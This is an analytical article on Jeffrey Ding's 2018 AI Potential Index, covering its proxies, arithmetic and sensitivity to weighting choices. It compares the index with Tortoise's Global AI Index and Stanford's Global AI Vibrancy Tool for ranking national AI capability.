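# Jeffrey Ding's AI Potential Index and composite measures of national AI capability

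## How Ding calculated the AI Potential Index

The AI Potential Index (AIPI) estimates a country's share of the world's artificial intelligence capability on a scale from 0 to 100. It comes from *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report on Chinese AI policy that Jeffrey Ding wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Ding gave China 17 points and the United States 33. The AIPI is a composite index, a single score that combines several different kinds of measurements, and it was an early attempt to measure national AI capability this way.

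Ding's index addressed whether China was winning an AI race. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. According to the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a minimum size for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ding compared the 2020 figure with a market researcher's estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, which meant the plan called for tenfold growth in three years.

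Press stories about an AI arms race multiplied that year, but the State Council was more modest about China's position. It ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that the country trailed developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Despite the very ambitious plan and widespread alarm, there was little measurement of what China could actually do.

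Ding's report has four parts. He places the plan among earlier Chinese technology policies and other countries' AI strategies, connects its features to the inputs that AI development needs, measures China's capabilities, and considers the consequences for safety, security, the economy and social control. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he worked from his own translations of Chinese policy texts, from a collection of published figures, and from conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. In each part he takes on one popular misconception. "China is winning the AI arms race" is the third, and the AIPI is most of his answer to it. (The rest of the answer is that China may define winning differently.)

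### Defining the thing to measure

Builders of composite indices follow a fairly standard method, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out in ten steps. Four are enough to produce a score: defining the concept, choosing indicators for it, normalising them (putting them on a common scale), and weighting and adding them. The other steps include filling gaps in the data, testing how much the result depends on the builder's choices, and presenting the result.

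Ding defined the AIPI as a country's share of total global AI capabilities. The name refers instead to potential, which is different because a country may have plenty of chips and engineers and still build mediocre systems. The OECD handbook warns index builders about this confusion. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending, an input, to the number of new products, an output, when only the outputs measure how well a country innovates. Most of Ding's indicators are inputs, such as money and people, but one of them, conference presentations, is an output. None measures how well a country's AI systems perform, so "potential" describes the index better than "capabilities", the word he and his readers mostly used.

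### The four drivers

Ding split the concept into four inputs to AI development, which he called drivers.

Hardware means the chips used to train and run AI systems. Ding thought hardware might be the hardest part of China's plan, since chips take a lot of money and many years to develop. He stressed graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for images and later found to be very efficient for training AI. A Microsoft researcher told *Wired* that one speech-recognition project would have taken four years longer without them.

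Data is a driver because machine learning needs a great deal of it. Chinese technology companies collected huge quantities from a population that adopted new technology early, and they often shared it with government agencies. Ding also saw a drawback in the Chinese authorities' policy of keeping data inside the country and foreign platforms out. The policy gave Chinese firms exclusive use of domestic data but could cut them off from data that other countries pooled.

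Research and algorithms covers the people who invent new methods and the work they publish. In Ding's account, Chinese researchers published a lot and could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere, but they produced less fundamental work than researchers in the leading countries. They also had less experience than AI researchers in the United States, nearly half of whom had worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter in China.

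Ding included the commercial AI sector because private firms were doing so much of the innovating. He contrasted AI with Chinese biotechnology, where the state had played a similar role but even the biggest companies were tiny compared with Alibaba or Tencent. Large firms also bought AI start-ups for their technology and staff. Of the 79 AI companies acquired between 2012 and July 2017, American buyers acquired 66 and Chinese buyers three.

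### Eight proxies

Nobody can measure "research and algorithms" directly, so Ding looked for proxies with reliable figures for both China and the United States, and chose eight.

| Driver | Proxy | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of world semiconductor production | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing for makers of FPGA chips | 2017 | $34.4 million (7.6% of world) | $192.5 million (42.4%) |
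| Data | Mobile users | 2016 | 1.4 billion (20.0%) | 416.7 million (5.5%) |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts | none given | 39,200 (13.1%) | 78,700 (26.2%) |
| Research and algorithms | Share of presentations at the AAAI conference | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Share of the world's AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial AI sector | Total investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | $2.6 billion (6.6%) | $17.2 billion (43.4%) |
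| Commercial AI sector | Share of world equity funding for AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |

Some of these proxies are more reliable than others. The financing figures for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) cover only two Chinese and two American companies, so half of each country's hardware score depends on how much money two firms had raised. The index has no separate proxy for GPUs, which Ding considered the best chips for training, even though four of the ten leading American chip-makers specialised in them and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. He deliberately left out supercomputers because their link to AI was still speculative.

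The AAAI figures come from a leading AI research conference and count each co-author by their employer's location. The figures stop in 2015, and Ding acknowledged that they might miss the current state of a fast-moving field. The expert count comes from a 2017 report by IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, which counted employees of AI companies. Other researchers counted LinkedIn profiles or conference-paper authors.

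Ding used the number of mobile users in each country as a proxy for data. He had projections of China's share of the world's data, which the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected to reach 20% by 2020 and a consultancy projected at 30% by 2030, but he could not find matching figures for the United States. The American figure for mobile users is larger than the American population, which suggests that the World Bank series he used counts subscriptions rather than people. More important, as Ding acknowledged in a note to the table, the proxy leaves out data that American companies gather from users abroad.

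### The arithmetic

To combine figures measured in dollars, people and conference talks, Ding converted each one into a country's percentage of the global total. He then took a simple average of the proxies within each driver.

| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8 | (50 + 42.4) / 2 = 46.2 |
| Data | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | (13.1 + 20.5) / 2 = 16.8 | (26.2 + 48.4) / 2 = 37.3 |
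| Commercial AI sector | (23 + 6.6 + 48) / 3 = 25.9 | (42 + 43.4 + 38) / 3 = 41.1 |

The last step is to average the four drivers:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1, which rounds to 17.
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5, which rounds to 33.

Ding considered the index's equal weights a starting point. He cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about which inputs matter most, and he invited readers to try other weights. The weights in a measure such as gross domestic product are easier to justify because they come from market prices, so a car counts for more than a loaf of bread because people pay more for it. No market sets the value of conference papers relative to semiconductors.

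Averaging in two stages gives the four drivers equal weight but the eight proxies unequal weights. Data has only one proxy, so mobile users make up a quarter of the score, while each of the three commercial figures makes up a twelfth.

A proxy that counts for only a twelfth of the index can still affect the result noticeably when its value is extreme. Ding wrote in the report that China's commercial AI sector was around a quarter of the size of the American one, yet in the index it scores 25.9 against 41.1, or more than three-fifths. The main reason is China's share of start-up funding, the last row of the proxy table, which was 48% in 2017, up from 11.3% the year before.

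The mobile figures also contain a small error. If 1.4 billion users are 20.0% of the world total, that total is 7.0 billion, but if 416.7 million are 5.5%, it is about 7.6 billion. Rounding can't account for a gap that wide, and the other proxies for which Ding printed both an amount and a share don't have this problem (both expert counts, for instance, imply about 300,000 experts worldwide). The error matters little, because using 7.6 billion for both countries would lower China's share of mobile users to 18.4% and its index score to 16.7, which still rounds to 17.

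### What a score of 17 means

Taken literally, China's score of 17 means that it held 17% of the world's AI capability in about 2017. Ding defined 100 as one country having complete control of AI technology. Because every component is a world share, the scores of all countries must add up to 100. Ding calculated scores only for China and the United States, which would leave about 50 points for the rest of the world, more than the United States and nearly three times as many as China.

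Because the AIPI uses each country's share of the world total, it also measures scale. It isn't adjusted for population or wealth, so a small country full of excellent AI researchers would score close to zero. The OECD handbook recommends adjusting for size to compare large and small countries fairly. Leaving size in seems right for Ding's purpose, since anyone worried about a race between great powers cares about totals.

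Averaging the drivers is harder to defend, because strength in one makes up for weakness in another. A country with every mobile phone on Earth and no chips, researchers or companies would score 25 on the AIPI, well ahead of China, though nobody would call it an AI power. A simple average also leaves out how the drivers affect one another. Ding observed that better chips improved the performance of algorithms, and new algorithms then made it possible to use more chips at once.

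Ding called the index a "first-cut" estimate and a rough guess, and wrote that its specific numbers mattered less than "their relative sizes and differences". He added that some factors could not be quantified, including the quality of data and the presence of a few researchers of genius. These warnings are fair, but focusing on relative sizes only partly guards against error, because the ratio of 17 to 33 comes from the same eight proxies as the scores, and a bad proxy distorts both.

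Press coverage focused on the ratio. GovAI's page on *Deciphering China's AI Dream* lists coverage of the report in *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*. Axios' headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), presented a measure of quantity as one of quality. Having half the share of the world's chips, experts and companies does not make a country's AI half as good. Axios also reported that the United States led on every metric except the volume of data. That is true of the four drivers, but China led on two of the eight proxies, mobile users and start-up funding.

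Ding suggested that analysts could compute scores for earlier years, project the trend and use the index to follow China's progress. The AIPI seems to have had only one edition, so its one pair of scores covers 2012 to 2017.

Two newer indices are easy to confuse with Ding's. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index has the same initials and is also a simple average of four parts, but the IMF normalises each indicator by subtracting the lowest country's value and dividing by the range, so the weakest country gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. A country gets the top score by ranking first, whereas on Ding's scale it would need to hold the entire world total. AFD (2026), the French development agency, has an index of AI readiness that appears online as the "AI Potential Index", with a global average of 53. On Ding's scale, where all the countries in the world share 100 points, the average would be about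 half a point.

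## How the result depends on weights and proxies

Ding wanted readers to use the AIPI to test arguments about which driver matters most. He tested one by Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had argued that data was the "primary means of production" in AI, so that China's lead in data would outweigh its deficits elsewhere. Ding calculated that for this to be true, data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other three drivers.

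### Testing Qi Lu's claim

Ding explains the method in a footnote. He multiplies each country's data score by a number x, divides the other three driver scores by the same x, and looks for the value of x that makes the two countries' totals equal. China's other three drivers add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the equation is:

20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

This simplifies to 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.25 and x is about 2.29. Multiplying data by 2.29 and dividing everything else by 2.29 makes data 5.25 times as important as each other driver. Ding seems to have reached "over four times" by rounding 2.29 down to 2 before squaring it. That figure is true but understates how important data would have to be to support Qi Lu's view. Data would need about 64% of the total weight, leaving 12% for each of the other drivers, and both countries would then score 18.6.

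An analyst could improve China's position further by giving less weight to hardware, its weakest driver. But even if hardware and research counted for nothing and the commercial sector took all the remaining weight, data would still need about 51% of the weight for China to match the United States. So on Ding's figures, Qi Lu's view requires data to matter more than all the other drivers combined.

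That claim is demanding, but the test doesn't quite refute it, because the test uses mobile users as the proxy for data. Ding cites a report by Sinovation and Eurasia Group that found Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. If the index used payments instead of mobile users, China's score would equal the US score with equal weights once China had about 78% of the world's mobile payments. Ding gives no world total, so we can't tell from his figures whether it did. He also cites an argument against Qi Lu from the policy researcher Helen Toner, that future algorithms might need less ready-made data, for instance because robots could train in simulations.

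### Equal weights and unequal influence

The four drivers influenced the result by different amounts, even though they were weighted equally. The United States led China by 15.4 points, and each driver contributed to that lead a quarter of the difference between the two countries' scores on that driver.

| Driver | American score minus Chinese score | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 40.4 | 10.1 |
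| Research and algorithms | 20.5 | 5.1 |
| Commercial AI sector | 15.2 | 3.8 |
| Data | −14.5 | −3.6 |
| Total | | 15.4 |

Hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Within hardware, the financing of four FPGA makers accounts for 4.35 points, more than the whole commercial sector does.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared each indicator's official weight with its actual influence in six composite indices. They measured influence by estimating the share of the variation in final scores that would disappear, on average, if one indicator were held constant.

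They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publications vary much more from one professor to the next, with a variance of 7 against 1 for the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the final scores, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of these, which must be a slip, since unrelated indicators' shares have to add up to 100%.)

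Rescaling all three indicators to the same variance fixes that problem, but correlations between them can still make their influence unequal. If professors who teach well also tend to do a lot of administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the dean's formula gives teaching and publications equal weight.

In real indices, too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the score. The Sustainable Society Index gave identical weights to two of its pillars, on the use of resources and on a sustainable world. Holding the resources pillar constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variation in countries' scores, while holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet the four indicators had nearly equal influence because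 they were so strongly correlated. Choosing better weights often can't solve this. Paruolo and colleagues tried to do so for five indices, and for four of them no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the builders intended.

Their measure is informative only with more than two countries, so the share of the gap is the nearest equivalent for the AIPI. Hardware accounts for the largest share because the two countries differ most there, as they do on publications in the dean's first case. Chips should account for a lot of America's lead if it really was that far ahead in them, but a worrying amount of the evidence for that comes from very few firms.

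According to Paruolo and colleagues, the weights in an average are rates of exchange between indicators, not measures of importance. In the AIPI, one percentage point of the world's mobile users makes up for two points of the semiconductor market, or for three points of start-up funding. At the weights Qi Lu would need, it makes up for more than ten points of the semiconductor market. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool now lets people choose their own weights, so they can see the choice, but it is no easier to make.

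### Changing the proxies

Ding's report contains several figures that he could have put into the index but didn't. The scores below are recalculations, not Ding's own results. They keep his equal weights for the four drivers and change only the proxies.

| Proxies | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's original eight | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Supercomputers replace both hardware proxies | 23.6 | 29.4 | 80% |
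| Supercomputers join the two hardware proxies | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61% |
| 2017 start-up funding alone for the commercial sector | 22.7 | 31.8 | 71% |
| Supercomputers alone and 2017 funding alone | 29.2 | 28.6 | 102% |
| A different source for total AI investment | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
| A narrower count of AI experts | 15.7 | 34.4 | 46% |

The supercomputer figures come from the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful machines. In June 2017 China had 159 of them (31.8%) and the United States 168 (33.6%). Three years earlier the United States had led 232 to 76, so China had almost caught up on this measure.

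Ding had decent reasons to leave out the supercomputer list. The link between supercomputers and AI was still speculative, and he cited the physicist Larry Smarr, who doubted that China's skill in building traditional supercomputers would matter much if other countries designed new ones specifically for AI. Ding's other hardware evidence looks bad for China. Its chip industry had raised 4.3% as much money as the American one, and its factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits. Adding supercomputers as a third proxy is defensible, but using them alone ignores this better evidence.

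The case for using start-up funding alone is weaker still, because one year's funding depends on a few deals. Peng (2018), in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, put the 2017 world total at just over $12.5 billion. Three Chinese computer-vision companies, Face++, SenseTime and CloudWalk, raised about $1.2 billion of that in one round each, roughly a fifth of all funding for Chinese start-ups. Machine Learning Times reported that China had 48% of the funding but only 9% of the deals.

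China's lead in AI funding didn't last. According to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019), the United States took 52.3% of venture investment in AI in 2018. China's share had risen just as abruptly, from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Had Ding used the 2016 share instead of the 2017 one and changed nothing else, China's index score would have been 14.1 instead of 17.1.

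More recent figures favour the United States much more strongly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, or 83% and 4% of the world total. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in one round that year. But Stanford HAI warns that private figures probably understate Chinese spending, since state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private investment it counts in China from 2013 to 2025. A funding proxy can therefore mislead because it omits state money, as well as because of the year it covers.

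If supercomputers alone represent hardware and 2017 funding alone represents the commercial sector, China overtakes the United States by about half a point. An analyst who wanted to show China ahead could have done so with figures Ding had already collected, but the case would have been weak because it needs both favourable choices at once, and each discards better evidence. Using the same world total of mobile users for both countries would also remove most of the lead.

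Ding's sources also disagreed about investment between 2012 and 2016. He used figures from the Wuzhen Institute, which put investment in Chinese AI companies at $2.6 billion. The report from IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, which supplied three of his other proxies, put it at $9.6 billion, or 33% of the world total, compared with 51% for American companies. Ding noted the disagreement and said it was unclear what period the larger estimate covered. The almost fourfold difference in China's total changes its index score by only about two points, because investment is one of three proxies in one of four drivers, and averaging limits the effect of any one doubtful figure.

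### Counting AI experts

Replacing Ding's count of AI experts moves the index in America's favour. *US AI Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that estimates of the number of AI experts vary hugely because the term has no accepted definition. Ding used Tencent's broad count of as many as 300,000 worldwide, which included both researchers and people working in the industry. The Canadian company Element AI counted only researchers with doctorates and found 22,064.

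Element AI searched LinkedIn for people whose profiles mentioned a PhD, specific AI concepts such as deep learning, and experience with suitable programming tools. It found 9,010 in the United States, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. That was 41% of the total. China had 2%, a figure Ding cited in his 2019 testimony, CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*.

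Element AI counted about one-ninth as many American experts as Tencent did, but only about one-ninetieth as many Chinese experts, roughly 440 compared with 39,200. Some of that difference may be real. Ding had already found that Chinese researchers were less experienced on average, and a count of PhDs would leave out many engineers who apply existing methods. But LinkedIn is a mostly Western platform, and IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* reported that Element AI acknowledged its method might miss experts in places like China and Japan. Its figure of roughly 440 for all of China looks too low to be accurate.

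The narrow count also depends on who is included. Element AI had previously estimated fewer than 10,000 experts worldwide by counting only people active at academic conferences. When it dropped its restriction on the date of the PhD, the total rose to as many as 90,000. According to IndustryWeek, the company also had a commercial reason to make talent look scarce, since it sold AI services to firms that couldn't hire their own experts.

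A broad count is better for estimating how many people can put AI into products, and a narrow one for judging who will invent new methods. Ding called this driver "research and algorithms", which fits the narrow definition better, but the broad source probably covered China better. The United States comes first in both counts. It still has by far the most AI researchers and developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), although the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

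### Which conclusions survive

The United States keeps its lead in the 2018 index under most weightings. If every possible set of weights for the four drivers is equally likely, China scores higher about 5% of the time, nearly always because data has most of the weight. The United States also stays ahead if any one driver is dropped. The gap is smallest without hardware, when China scores 20.9 and the United States 28.0. Without data, the scores are 16.2 for China and 41.5 for the United States.

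Another test replaces the simple average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the four driver scores and takes the fourth root, so a strong driver can't easily make up for a very weak one. This lowers China's score to 15.0, because of its low hardware score, and the United States' score to 25.0, because of its low data score.

Some index builders now publish tests like these. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries on how responsibly they develop and use AI, includes checks with equal weights, with geometric averages and with individual indicators left out. The choices mattered most for some countries in the middle of the ranking, where small changes in score can alter rank. Ding compared only two countries, and their scores were far apart, so their order is easier to defend than a ranking of many countries.

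The claim that China had half of America's AI capability is much less secure. Changing one proxy at a time gives China a score between 46% and 80% of the American one, and dropping a driver can lower it to 39%. Ding's figures support the conclusion that China was behind in 2017 by roughly a fifth to three-fifths.

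## The Global AI Index and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Ding scored two countries once, while two later composite indices rank dozens and appear in new editions roughly every year. Tortoise Media, a British news company, launched the Global AI Index in 2019 and now publishes it through The Observer, the newspaper it bought in 2025. Stanford HAI runs the other, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Both rank the United States first and China second, but their rankings of other countries differ considerably.

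### Scale, intensity and government plans

Tortoise divides the Global AI Index into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, which is mainly regulation and public opinion. Innovation covers research and development. Investment covers the commercial sector and government strategy. Most of this overlaps with Ding's four drivers, but the AIPI had no comparable measure of government strategy.

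Unlike Ding, Tortoise also adjusts for size. It measures both scale, a country's total AI capacity, and intensity, its capacity relative to its population or economy. According to Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy*, scale makes up about 75% of the overall score and intensity about 25%. Singapore, with roughly six million people, scores 100 for intensity, the United States 73 and China 33. If Tortoise takes a simple weighted average, intensity alone gives Singapore about 17 points more than China, which largely explains why a city-state ranks third in the world. Intensity may help someone choosing where to start an AI company, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing great powers.

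The first edition of the index covered 54 countries. SecurityInformed reports 62 for 2023 and 83 for 2024, and Taiwan News reports 93 for 2025. The number of indicators fell from 122 in 2024, according to loveMONEY's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked*, to 108 in 2025, drawn from 24 sources, according to Taiwan News. Changing the indicators can change a country's rank, so some of Taiwan's five-place rise in 2025 could have come from the revision.

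In 2019 Tortoise forecast that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years, or between 2024 and 2029. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* reports that the United States was still firmly in first place in the 2025 edition of the index.

Saudi Arabia ranked first in the world on the Global AI Index's government strategy sub-pillar in 2024. Cesareo and White, in *Global AI Index*, explain that this sub-pillar measures governments' commitment by their spending pledges and national strategies. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* describes it as planned spending on things like training and research infrastructure. A government can therefore score well before it has trained anyone or built anything. Counting plans is defensible, because money promised today may become capacity in a few years. But Ding treated China's 2017 plan as an ambition and measured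 how far the country was from meeting it, whereas in the Global AI Index such a plan adds to the score. Saudi Arabia's strategy includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI, and publishing the strategy can itself move the country part of the way towards that goal.

### How Stanford calculates vibrancy

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Their version ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight pillars. They first rescale each indicator in the same way as the IMF, but from 0 to 100:

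score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, for example, the United States produced 61 notable machine-learning models and China 15. If the lowest country produced none, China scores about 25 on that indicator. Each pillar's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is a weighted average of the pillars.

| Pillar | Default weight (0–10) | Share of the index | Examples of indicators |
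|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Publications, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Semiconductor exports, supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | National strategy, AI laws |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Conference papers on fairness, privacy and safety |
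| Education | 2 | 5.7% | AI degree programmes in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Gender balance of AI talent |

Four senior members of the team each chose weights, and the team used the median. The weights reflect data coverage as well as importance. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave both low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three of the 42 indicators got a weight of zero for similar reasons, so only 39 affect the default ranking. A country with no figure for an indicator gets the median of the other countries.

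Multiplying each indicator's weight by its pillar's weight gives some odd results. Having a national AI strategy counts for 4.4% of the index, as does the number of AI laws a country has passed. Notable models count for 3.7%, about the same as internet speed, and private investment counts for 3.6%. The strategy indicator is a yes or no, so a country gains 4.4 points by publishing a strategy. In the 2023 ranking, that was almost half the gap between the United Kingdom in third place, with 27.21, and Singapore in tenth, with 18.15.

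Users can change these weights with sliders running from 0 to 10, as Ding had invited his readers to do by hand. Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, says in *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that the team built in this flexibility because people disagree about what defines a country's standing in AI.

Adjusting the pillar weights with the tool's sliders probably can't change which country comes first. AffairsCloud's *Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* reports that the United States led all seven pillars of the latest version. If so, its weighted average is the highest under any set of pillar weights. China can come first only if a user puts enough weight on particular indicators within the pillars, such as patents, of which it was granted nearly three times as many as the United States in 2023. In Ding's index, by contrast, enough weight on data could put China ahead.

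Users can also switch the tool to a per-capita view, which ranks Luxembourg first for 2023 with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. In the ordinary view, four indicators that measure rates rather than totals, such as the share of a country's LinkedIn members with AI skills, make up a third of the economy pillar. They lifted Luxembourg to 26.25 on Stanford's separate index of economic competitiveness, within a point of China's 27.09.

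The November 2025 update of the tool, described in Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues' *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), extended the data through 2024 and streamlined the indicators. AffairsCloud and AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* both report that the number of indicators used for the ranking fell from 42 to 23, and that a new talent pillar replaced education and diversity, leaving seven pillars. Stanford HAI has promised another update by the end of 2026, but as of early December the 2025 version still appeared to be the latest.

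### Where India ranks

India is third in Stanford's latest ranking. In The Observer's 2025 edition it comes somewhere below Taiwan, which is 16th.

| Rank | Stanford, 2025 release | Score | The Observer, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 | United States |
| 2 | China | 36.95 | China |
| 3 | India | 21.59 | Singapore |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 | United Kingdom |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 | South Korea |
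| 6 | Singapore | 16.43 | France |
| 7 | Spain | 16.37 | Israel |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 16.06 | Canada |
| 9 | Japan | 16.04 | Germany |
| 10 | Canada | 15.56 | United Arab Emirates |

Seven countries are in both lists. Some of the differences in rank mean very little, because only 1.7 points separate fourth place from tenth in Stanford's ranking. India's difference is more meaningful, because it scores more than four points above South Korea.

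Population adjustment is one likely reason for the gap. Stanford's default ranking relies mostly on totals, and a country of 1.4 billion people can have high totals even if AI activity per person is low. In The Observer's index, about a quarter of the score depends on intensity, which India's large population lowers. China's population has the same effect, but China keeps second place because its totals are so much larger.

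The choice of indicators also affects the rankings. In the 2023 data India ranked first for citations of AI conference papers, second for AI projects on the software site GitHub and on two measures of social media discussion of AI, and third for journal publications. Those five indicators made up about 12% of Stanford's total weight at the time. Fattorini and colleagues contrast their focus on AI-specific measures with the Global AI Index's use of broader ones, such as total public spending on research and development. Broader measures probably favour rich countries.

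There is some statistical evidence for this. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, estimated how index scores vary with income per person. A doubling of income was associated with about 2.6 more points in Tortoise's index, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance in Stanford's tool. The evidence is only suggestive because most of Stanford's 36 countries are fairly rich, which makes any effect of income harder to detect. Still, it is consistent with a large, relatively poor country ranking higher in Stanford's tool than in Tortoise's index.

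Differences in country coverage explain very little of India's higher rank in Stanford's list. The 2024 list of 36 countries omits Taiwan, which would leave India with one fewer competitor, but it includes all of The Observer's top ten.

Stanford's revision also changed India's rank. The 2024 paper ranked India fourth for 2023, with a score of 25.54. AffairsCloud, describing the 2025 release, puts India seventh for the same year, presumably because of the new method and revised data. India then rose to third for 2024 with 21.59, a lower score than its original one for 2023. AI Spectrum India suggests that the new talent pillar suits India's strengths, but the revision as a whole seems to have lowered its 2023 rank. The reported rise from seventh to third would therefore be only one place if measured from the original 2023 ranking.

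### When half means half

In Stanford's latest results, China's score of 36.95 is 47% of the American score of 78.60. In Ding's AIPI, China's score was 53% of the American one, which Axios summarized in a headline as "half as good". The same headline would fit Stanford's scores, but the two percentages measure different things, so their similarity does not mean that one confirms the other.

A ratio makes sense when zero means a country has none of the thing being measured. For example, a country with 10% of the world's AI companies has half as many as a country with 20%. A ratio still makes sense when such shares are averaged, as in the AIPI, where China's average share of the world total across the four drivers was about half of America's.

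Stanford's rescaling can distort the ratios between countries. Suppose three countries have 100, 60 and 20 AI researchers. Their scores are 100, 50 and 0, so the second country appears to have half as many researchers as the first when it has 60% as many. Now replace the third country with one that has 50 researchers. The second country's score drops from 50 to 20, although neither its number of researchers nor the leader's has changed.

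This hardly matters for some indicators. If the lowest country has close to nothing, as is likely for private investment, the scores keep roughly the same ratios as the original amounts. Other indicators have no useful zero. One measures whether social media posts about AI are positive or negative, on a scale from −100 to 100, where "half as much sentiment" has no clear meaning.

The yes-or-no indicator for national strategies causes a different distortion. The United States and China both have strategies, so as long as at least one country in the ranking lacks one, each gets the same 4.4 points. In the 2023 ranking China scored 40.17 and the United States 70.06, a ratio of 57%. Take away the 4.4 points from both and it falls to 54%, though nothing about either country's research, chips or companies is different. (Fattorini and colleagues call the American score "nearly double" the Chinese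 one. It was 1.74 times as high.)

Some index builders avoid the problem of changing samples by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. In the Human Development Index, the United Nations sets the lower limit for life expectancy at 20 years and the upper limit at 85, so adding a country doesn't change the other countries' scores. Fixed limits make scores comparable over time, but they don't make the ratios between scores meaningful. A life expectancy of 72 gives a score of 0.8 and one of 46 gives half that, 0.4, even though 46 is well over half of 72.

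Comparisons between Stanford's editions need similar care. China's score fell from 57% of the American one in the 2024 paper to 47% in the 2025 release. The set of indicators also shrank by almost half, so the scores alone can't establish that China fell further behind on the things Stanford measures, though it may well have. In the 2024 paper, the United States overtook China only in 2018, so China was ahead in 2017, even though Ding put it at about half the American level around that time. Fattorini and colleagues warn that missing data can affect comparisons across years.

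### How much AI indices agree

Levy Yeyati also checked how closely different AI indices agree. He calculated the correlation between countries' scores on each pair of indices, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. He started with Tortoise's index, Stanford's, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and the OECD's Going Digital indicators. The average correlation over these ten pairs was 0.47. When he added two governance indices, the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average over all 21 pairs fell to 0.33, which implies an average of about 0.2 for the 11 new pairs.

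| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

A correlation of 0.47 between two indices means that one accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. It isn't the percentage of cases in which they agree, so it doesn't support Levy Yeyati's conclusion that the rankings "often disagree as much as they agree".

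The paper also has some problems with its data. It says Stanford's tool includes no Latin American countries, but Brazil and Mexico are both on Stanford's list. The sample sizes under one chart add up to 364 countries for Oxford Insights' index, far more than exist, so some must appear more than once. The general pattern is believable, but the exact averages deserve some caution.

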